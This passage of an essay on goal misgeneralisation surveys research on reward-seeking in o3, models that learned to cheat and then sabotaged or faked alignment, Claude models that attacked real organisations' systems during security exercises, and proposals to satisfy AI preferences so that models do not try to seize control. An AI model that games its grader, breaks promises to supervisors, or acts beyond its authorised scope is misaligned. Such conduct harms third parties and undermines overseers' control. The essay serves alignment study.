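Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from the same argument. In a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they describe a mature AI's preferences as "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match ours, however we train it. The review compares this to a lottery, where anyone can be confident that a given ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. If countless goals fit the training and only a few are good for people, the AI will probably end up with a bad one.

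Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. They mainly target the prediction that AIs will scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' goals while planning to pursue others. But their reply applies to any argument that counts goals.

For example, one network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen, so training evidently doesn't choose at random from the functions that fit.

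Training also succeeds even though networks can learn bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. The weights of these networks were close to those of networks that generalised well, yet ordinary training avoided the bad solutions and found one that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

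Counting also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Likewise, the healer's chance of valuing health is 1/2 if the options are "health" and "something else", but 1/3 if they are the three goals from the crowded ward. The essay concludes that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the method of counting reflects how training works. Belrose and Pope think this evidence is negligible, which Belrose says is what "no evidence" meant.

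In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, critics responded that one should count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. Suppose a network's weights were 20 on-off switches. If a simple rule requires particular settings for 5 of them, the other 15 can be in any position, so 32,768 arrangements produce that rule. A rule that requires 12 particular settings is produced by only 256. Simple rules are therefore more common among networks, which would explain why networks generalise.

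I think this makes counting goals a defensible way to think about training again, but the argument now depends on which goals are simple for a network to learn, not just on how many are possible. The simplest goal isn't necessarily the one designers want. "Go right" is probably simpler than "find the coin and go to it", and the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal apart from its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that a longer search would find odd plans that the classifier happened to rate low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue it would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

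This is a good reason not to assume that a healer with a drive to heal would plan cleverly to satisfy it. But the hospital's patients would still go without their operations, and the published definitions of goal misgeneralisation require only the wrong behaviour. Belrose and Pope say that training has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet, but designers may not know which situations those are.

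### How far the mazes can carry either view

The maze results support Belrose and Pope's claim that training is much more likely to produce some of the goals that fit than others. If all of them had been equally likely, 57 numbers could not have predicted so many agents' choices. The CoinRun results also support the claim. When the coin was moved in 2% of the training levels, agents mostly learned to get the coin, even though many strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

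The same results show that a regular preference can be for the wrong thing. If designers train an agent on red crosses because they want it to pursue red things, its strong preference for crosses is a predictable failure. Brown and Young's agents also kept preferences from a stage of training that had ended, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed by chance. These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that good performance in training is weak evidence of what an agent will pursue elsewhere, but not their view that the result is almost certain to be bad.

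The maze experiments give neither side much evidence about advanced AI. The agents chose between objects with two obvious features and could not change their surroundings, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an AI would do once it had many new options. Behaviour can also change abruptly as networks grow, as it did with the traffic agents. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. They note that the preference for shape reflects a known tendency of such networks, and that much longer training might weaken the influence of striking features and earlier goals.

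Their approach could still help designers predict what a healer will value. They could train many small healers in different simulated wards, offer them choices that never arose in training, and fit a model to what they do. But the designers would have to decide what to include in the model, such as injuries, bandages or patients' thanks. If the healers valued something missing from that list, the model could not represent it.

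## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Brown and Young's maze agents chose between colours and shapes. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, so it can also form ideas about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. A model trained to write good code might therefore aim to write code that its users want or code that the grader will reward. Both goals produce the same code as long as the grader rewards what users want. Gopher's needless questions don't help distinguish these goals, because they came from examples in a prompt, not from reinforcement learning.

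### Separating the grader from the user

Researchers found out what the CoinRun agent was following by moving the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly tested OpenAI's model o3 by changing its beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

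Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can give misleading results, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or realise it is being tested. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, textbooks and meeting transcripts, using about 4,600 documents for each set of claims. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

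Teaching the model about one party at a time did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must want it too, and adopted it. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

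gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B)

If the first copy uses style A 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that has a fixed preference for style A would use it equally often in both copies, so the gap would be zero.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned copies for each of four stages of one o3 training run. This run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

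Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stage to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, so the later model had not just become more obedient to whatever it had read. On some tests, though, the growth was small or uncertain.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

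| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early model and about 68 for the late model. The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

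If a model follows its grader rather than serving the user, its goal has misgeneralised only if the grader was always right during training. If the grader made mistakes, following it scored higher than serving the user, so the fault lay in the reward. Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows what the model follows, but not whether the grader made mistakes during training.

### How far to trust the measurement

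The late o3 model sometimes wrote about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to detect this behaviour, the early and late models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%, so someone who only read the models' reasoning would miss some cases.

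To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. In the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which it showed leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which started out favouring the grader.

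The growth during training comes from a single run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not make it seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that their training recipe did not suit it. They had to revise their documents and recipe many times to get reliable results.

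The late o3 model may be pursuing something other than reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might follow the grader to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that seeks reward itself and one like this, because the two behave alike while a grader is present. They would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything the second model was pursuing.

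### How a strategy spreads in training

Turner's account of reinforcement learning explains why training strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, but not how fast one strategy should displace another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, addresses this question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training systems.

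The basic idea resembles natural selection. In a simple model borrowed from evolutionary biology, if a trait appears in a share p of a model's attempts, each round of training changes that share in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward of attempts with the trait and R₀ the average without it. If the trait raises the reward by 0.2, the expression is about 0.002 when 1% of attempts have the trait and 0.05 when half do, so a common trait spreads about 25 times as fast as a rare one. Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models just before reinforcement learning, calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics. They mean that a model's starting habits can decide which of several good strategies it ends up with.

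Varied training can help a rare strategy overcome that disadvantage. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either by a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. At first it is 1,000 times as likely to use the trick. Each round uses one kind of task and multiplies the weights of the two approaches that work on it by 1.01, so following the grader gains from every round, while each trick gains only from rounds on its own kind of task. The table shows the result after 1,000 rounds in total.

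| Kinds of task | Rounds on each | Attempts that follow the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

This assumes that both approaches succeed equally often and that what the model learns about graders on one task carries over completely to the next, neither of which will be exactly true. *Physics of RL*, which uses a different toy model, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

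This differs from the results from games, where more varied levels made agents pursue the right goal because the added levels penalised the wrong one. Once the coin was sometimes placed elsewhere, an agent that ran to the end of the level could get no reward. Adding new kinds of coding task does not penalise a model for following the grader, because the grader determines the reward. Where the grader is wrong, a model that follows it scores higher than one that serves the user.

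Doing what the user wants also works across tasks. In the toy calculation, this strategy would gain from every round too, and it would stay ahead of following the grader if it started out more common. Variety should therefore remove narrow tricks, but it can't by itself favour one of two general goals that always earn the same reward. A model's starting habits might favour one, and so might the grader's mistakes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four sets of tasks with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Each time a model succeeds this way, it is rewarded for attending to the score rather than the task.

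### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A healer that has learned to wound people for points might do so only where it can earn points, or it might have stopped caring about people's welfare altogether. Researchers have found evidence of both patterns in language models that learned to cheat.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also began to cooperate with malicious actors, pretend to be better aligned than it was, and attempt sabotage. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, later reproduced some of this wider misbehaviour.

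One explanation, which Højmark and colleagues mention, is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. If so, telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable should weaken the effect, because taking it no longer goes against what the developers want. This technique, called inoculation prompting, only partly reduces the effect.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a different result. Two models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, learned to cheat in varied coding environments and kept cheating in different kinds of environments. But they showed essentially no other bad behaviour in tests of character, or in any test without a reward they could see or guess. They learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, whereas Anthropic's models were first given information about cheating. That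 might explain why the results differ, but the base models and training tasks were also different.

Anthropic has since trained a variant of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a test in which this variant and eight ordinary Claude models were given a simulated security exercise that they could not complete honestly. They could succeed only by attacking a simulated outside company, and the instructions ruled out success by unrelated weaknesses. The variant attacked the company in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%). None of the ordinary models did, including Opus 4.8.

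The comparison with the ordinary Opus 4.8 is good evidence that training on cheating caused the difference. It does not show that the variant had become malicious in general. The attack still served the task, so it fits the narrower pattern as well as the wider one.

### A simulated exercise in real systems

Anthropic's assessment also covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises that did not involve those organisations. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret held by a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models worked alone, never tried to hide what they had done, and pursued no goal beyond the exercise.

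Anthropic first described three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). At the time, Anthropic believed the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation as too simple in September, after finding that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish their tasks.

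The September assessment replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to test what the models believed and how much those beliefs mattered. If a false belief were the whole explanation, correcting it should stop the attack.

The important belief for Claude Opus 4.7 was that it had permission. It recognised that its target was a real company and, when asked, usually replied that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model took some action against the target in 69% of replays without this evidence and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly reading public pages and other data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake about permission therefore explains much of what it did, but it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5%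 of replays, even though it was about to attack a real business.

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. During the incident, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. The model in the incident had clearly interpreted the evidence that way after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence raised how often it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence.

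The model didn't carry out its original plan only when it was told unambiguously that the target was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

### A mistaken belief, a wrong goal or both

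A simple calculation shows why a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5. Let p be the chance that the target is real, B the value of completing the exercise and H the harm of attacking a real victim. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

At one point in a replay, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. At those odds, it should continue only if attacking a real victim is less than 19 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. Even at 1%, the limit is 99 times, and leaving an exercise unfinished does almost no harm, so the model's own estimate gave it good reason to stop.

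The objection is that a model's stated probability may not reflect what it believes. Anthropic found that the model's answers shifted with the wording of the question, and that it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers it thought were private and 13% of its other answers. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed weak signs of unspoken doubt. But if the model privately thought the target more likely to be real than it admitted, its decision to continue looks worse.

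Mythos 5 therefore seems to have had both a mistaken belief and a badly weighted goal. It usually stopped when it was certain that the harm was real, but it gave too little weight to harm that was merely possible, and its drive to finish the task seems to have distorted how it judged the evidence. A third model, which Anthropic has not released, showed the same distortion. However, it gave up in every replay in which it was told, soon after its target disappeared, that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty.

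Training could have produced the false belief much as it taught the CoinRun agent to run right. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumed its surroundings were simulated would usually have been correct and would have scored as well as one that checked. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards that assumption.

The drive to finish is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense only if the training reward was correct. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the drive. Some training tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it because the setting was simulated. If such episodes earned reward, misspecification contributed to the drive. But this behaviour became rarer during training, which suggests that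 the reward did not consistently encourage it.

There is better evidence that training lacked situations in which giving up was right. Anthropic had built environments where a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and only accepting failure earned reward. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final model had a median of 4, while a version trained with more of these environments had a median of 2. This supports goal misgeneralisation as part of the explanation, because Anthropic reduced the problem by adding situations that separate finishing a task from doing what the designers want.

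In simulated exercises designed to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The tests can't show whether either model would be more careful with a real target that it had mistaken for a simulated one.

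The added environments also can't show why a model learned to stop. A model whose goal is to stay within its limits would stop at a legitimate obstacle, but so would a reward-seeking model that had learned that graders now reward stopping. Researchers could distinguish the two with Højmark and colleagues' method, teaching one copy of the model that the grader rewards stopping while the developers want the task finished, and another copy that the grader rewards finishing while the developers want it to stop.

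## Drives that stop when the need is met

Anthropic found that a model learned when to stop if its training included tasks in which giving up earned the reward. Another approach is to build the stopping point into the reward, as in hunger. A meal has high value to a starving animal, little to one that has nearly eaten enough, and negative value to one that is full. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps a quantity such as its temperature near a fixed level, called the set point. A healer whose drive had full health as its set point would gain no further reward once everyone in the ward was well.

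### Hunger as a reward function

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a form of reinforcement learning. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h*. The drive measures how far these levels are from their set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

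The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the drive. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single level, the drive is the square of the shortfall, so an animal that is three units short of food has a drive of 9. The first unit it eats gives a reward of 5, the second 3 and the third 1. A fourth takes it past the set point and gives a reward of -1. If it ate all six units at once, it would end up three units above the set point and get no reward.

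Such an animal can't profit by making itself hungrier first. Going from three units short to four costs it 7, and eating that unit later earns back 7, which is worth only 6.3 if γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step later. Keramati and Gutkin prove this in general by adding up the discounted rewards on any path that ends at the set point:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Here D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The return can never exceed the starting drive, and any extra hunger along the way lowers it. The policy that earns the most reward therefore keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest.

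This result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the second term disappears and detours carry no penalty, so an agent could nearly starve and still recover all the reward it had lost. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. With γ at 0.997, as in the Pokémon experiment, the penalty for each step of extra hunger is only 0.3% of the drive it adds. A discount factor that high still ranks the policies correctly, but by a narrow margin.

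### What the healer would earn

For the healer, the drive can be the total number of missing health points, so the reward is the net reduction in injury. This keeps the earlier reward for each point restored but adds an equal penalty for each point lost, which removes the incentive to strike. If a patient arrives with three points missing, the healer can receive a total reward of at most 3, however long it works.

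The reward allows some injuries. Suppose only surgery can restore the three missing points, and the healer's cut removes one more before the operation restores all four. The cut reduces the reward by 1 and the recovery adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the healer correctly chooses to operate.

Animals also move away from a set point to avoid moving further from it later. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the cooling in response to the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a homeostatic reward learned the same response.

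A small payment outside the drive can bring the healer's loop back. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for each piece of very tasty food, whatever the animal's hunger. With ordinary food, a simulated agent that started 50 units short stopped at the set point. With tasty food it settled above it. Now suppose the healer earns a bonus T for each treatment, perhaps because patients thank it. A strike costs 1 and the treatment that follows earns 1 + T one step later, so the loop pays if

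T > (1 − γ) / γ

The thanks must be worth more than 0.11 when γ is 0.9, but only more than about 0.003 when γ is 0.997. This may also be why people work up an appetite before a big dinner, since a good meal gives pleasure beyond relieving hunger.

The designers also have to decide whose injuries count. Suppose the healer's drive covers only people in the ward, and somebody arrives missing three health points. If the arrival doesn't affect the reward, healing the newcomer over the next three steps adds about 2.44, so the healer benefits from accidents elsewhere. If the arrival counts as a loss of 3, the healer is 0.56 worse off even after healing the newcomer, and does better by keeping them out. Counting everyone in the village, whether or not they are in the ward, removes both incentives.

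Even then, the healer might misjudge the quantity it regulates. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals estimate from taste how much a food will reduce their hunger, because digestion is too slow to guide learning. Saccharin tastes as if it will reduce hunger but contains no energy. In another experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight into their stomachs. A healer that judged injury by how loudly patients groaned could reach its set point by gagging them, without treating their injuries.

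### Language models told to keep a level

Agents trained on a homeostatic reward can learn to regulate themselves, at least in simple simulations. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), for example, an agent learned to hold its stores of two resources close to different set points. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead tested whether language models would keep to a set point described in a prompt.

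The experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step it read the current levels and its latest rewards as text and replied with numbers. The rewards did not change the models' weights.

In the simplest task, the model kept one internal level near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. A second task had two independent levels. In a third, the model split at most ten units per step between two kinds of harvest, and each additional unit of a harvest earned less than the one before. In the last task, it harvested potatoes that grew back more slowly when fewer remained.

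Both models usually kept a single level under control. With two levels or two harvests to manage, they often began well and then increased one quantity without limit. The table shows how five of the published failures ended.

| Model | Task | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Two levels | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| GPT-4o mini | Two levels | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
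| GPT-4o mini | Two levels | A 3 above target, B 131 above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two harvests | A total 1,076, B total 154 |
| GPT-4o mini | Two harvests, with a hint to balance them | A total 125, B total 1,105 |

In the potato task, one model harvested too little and the other too much, though neither used up the supply. The hint in the last row of the table reduced the failures in the harvest task but did not eliminate them.

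Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic but give no failure rate, and some runs succeeded to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that a model which began to maximise one quantity usually didn't recover. They show individual runs instead of averages because averaging a run that favours A with one that favours B would make them look balanced. That is a fair reason for showing the runs, but they could still have counted the failures.

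### Maximising or repeating a pattern

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, a tendency that might come from reinforcement learning. Their training may have added up different objectives, so that a gain in one could make up for any loss in another. Long, repetitive tasks may gradually disturb a model's internal state. Or the models may have copied their own recent answers instead of following the instructions.

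The most extreme run fits the last explanation best. GPT-4o mini chose 15 units of B, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and with a few interruptions it kept adding 5 until it reached 325. Food was unlimited, so a model maximising food could have chosen a million units at once. These choices look more like the continuation of a number sequence. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours this kind of explanation, but leaves open why the failures appear only when there are several objectives.

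Other research gives some support to both copying and a lack of ability as explanations. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes agents that become locked into their early assumptions and habits during long tasks, and distinguishes this from failures caused by missing skills. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that language agents can fail abruptly once they have too many connected facts to keep track of. That might explain why two levels were harder than one, although two independent levels are not much to track.

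The reward may also be a cause, because the tasks rewarded consumption itself as well as staying near the target, much like the bonus for tasty food. But the single-level task had the same bonus, and both models mostly handled it. The bonus alone also can't explain why the model regulated A but not B in one run. B ended almost 11,000 above its target, while A was never more than 10 away from its own in the published steps.

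The closest newer tests involve groups of agents sharing a resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models tended to use up all the apples in a simulated environment, while groups of people usually left some to grow back. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents that took almost exactly the sustainable half of a resource in ordinary rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round because they had divided the whole supply among themselves instead of that half. Such a mistake could destroy the resource even if no agent wanted more than its share.

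BioBlue is therefore good evidence that describing a set point to a model doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to it for long. It is weak evidence that language models have an underlying drive to maximise, and it doesn't test what they would learn from training on a homeostatic reward.

### Settling for good enough

An agent could also pursue an ordinary reward less intensely. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that scores above a threshold.

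A healer whose drive stops when the need is met can still harm its patient. Suppose it earns a point for each health point restored and accepts any plan worth at least 2.5. Healing the patient and then waiting earns 2.71, while healing and then alternating strikes with heals earns 6.16. Both plans meet the threshold, so the threshold gives the healer no reason to prefer the first.

A healer that had learned a drive to perform healing would do worse in a ward where everyone is well. Waiting scores 0 by that drive, so the healer would have to injure someone to reach any threshold above 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it could stop after one strike and one heal. That is much better than endless striking, but the threshold limits how much healing the healer wants, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's set point applies to the need. If the healer wanted to give five treatments a day, it would still have to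 injure people five times a day in that ward.

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different kind of limit called a quantilizer. It takes a range of plans believed to be fairly safe, such as those a human nurse might follow, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each plan by how likely the nurse would be to choose it. Even if all the harmful plans are in that top fraction, the chance of picking one is at most 1/q times the chance that the nurse would pick one.

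If one in 100,000 of the nurses' plans involves deliberately injuring a patient and q is 1%, the healer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 1,000. Over a hundred independent choices, the chance of choosing at least one such plan could be almost 10%. Raising q to 10% cuts the maximum risk per choice to one in 10,000 but makes the healer more like an average nurse. The protection depends on how safe the nurses' behaviour is, just as the protection from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from a base policy depends on how safe that policy is.

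### Satisfying the drive

If an agent has acquired an unintended drive, its developers might be able to satisfy it harmlessly. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such drives to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure they don't have to. Similarly, if a model has a drive for high scores from its grader, developers could give it a high score after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. They would lose little by doing this, because they can calculate the update the score would produce without applying it to the model they deploy.

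To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the model a choice. It could take a guaranteed payment, or a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the model was roughly indifferent. A model with only such preferences should then try to seize control only if

chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise

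A model that is 90% sure the developers will pay needs a chance of success above about 89%, but this falls to about 50% if it is only 50% sure. The method therefore depends on developers keeping their promises and on the model believing them.

Whether this would work for the healer depends on what it wants. The designers can easily satisfy it if it wants points, or if it wants to perform treatments and will accept simulated patients. If it will accept only real injuries, someone has to get hurt to satisfy it. If it values each further treatment as much as the last, no fixed number of treatments will satisfy it.

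Redwood Research thinks identifying these preferences is probably the biggest obstacle. When the essay's author tried an early version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined both options. It's hard to tell whether the model had no such preferences or withheld them because it expected disapproval.

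Satisfying a drive could also make a model lazier if the drive was what kept it trying after repeated failures. Redwood Research suggests testing for this and correcting it with a little more training, but says the training might make the model harder to satisfy. Hidden goals are a greater danger. If a model mostly wants high scores but also wants power, satisfying its desire for high scores could leave it freer to pursue power. For these reasons, Redwood Research recommends the method mainly for models that largely want to help and cannot yet overpower their developers, and doesn't expect it to work on AI systems far more powerful than people.

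### Guarding the set point

An agent that has reached its set point may still have reason to act, because something could push it away again. Suppose everyone in the ward is well, but at each step there is a one in 1,000 chance of a fall that removes ten health points. The expected loss is 0.01 points per step, so a healer that cares only about injury has a reason to tie everyone to their beds. If its drive is the square of the missing points, as in the hunger example, the expected increase in drive is ten times as large. Keramati and Gutkin consider their model's avoidance of rare, severe deviations a strength, but the same caution gives the healer more reason to prevent every accident.

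Maintaining a set point could also lead an agent to seek influence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes agents that must maintain their own bodies, and argues that over long periods this pushes them to "preserve and expand future options". The paper argues that this can lead to care, since an agent has to understand how others affect its future. But an agent could respond to the same pressure by controlling anyone who might limit its options.

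However, these incentives are limited, so other drives can outweigh them. If tying someone up counts as a loss of one point of freedom per step, it isn't worth doing to save 0.01 points of health. A healer rewarded for each treatment can gain from every further injury, whereas one that keeps health at a set point can gain only by removing the remaining risk. This seems an advantage, but it requires the designers to include freedom, and anything else people would object to losing, among the drives. BioBlue's tasks also had a range around each target within which deviations weren't penalised. With such a range, the healer wouldn't intervene over scratches but would still have a reason to prevent serious injuries.

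### Learning a different drive from the right reward

A reward with the right set point can still teach the wrong goal. In the crowded ward, the healer never reaches the set point during training, so training can't show whether it would stop there.

The designers can fix this gap by letting the healer finish its work during training. If each fifty-step shift starts with forty missing points, a healer that treats someone at every step has ten steps left with nobody to treat. A healer driven to perform healing would then start striking people, and its reward would fall. Longer training episodes helped Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agents in the same way.

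The correction may be weak if the discount factor is high. With γ at 0.997, striking a well person and healing them on the next step lowers the return by 0.003 under a reward for net reduction. Under a penalty of 1 per missing point per step, the same loop lowers it by 1. Both rewards rank policies in the same order, but the second makes the difference over 300 times as large, so other variation in the healer's score is less likely to obscure it during learning.

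Even then, the healer can learn only from what happens in its training wards. It could learn that people should be healthy, or that striking people never earns a reward once a ward is full of healthy patients. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour in every training shift, but the second might not stop the healer from striking a healthy person it met on the road.
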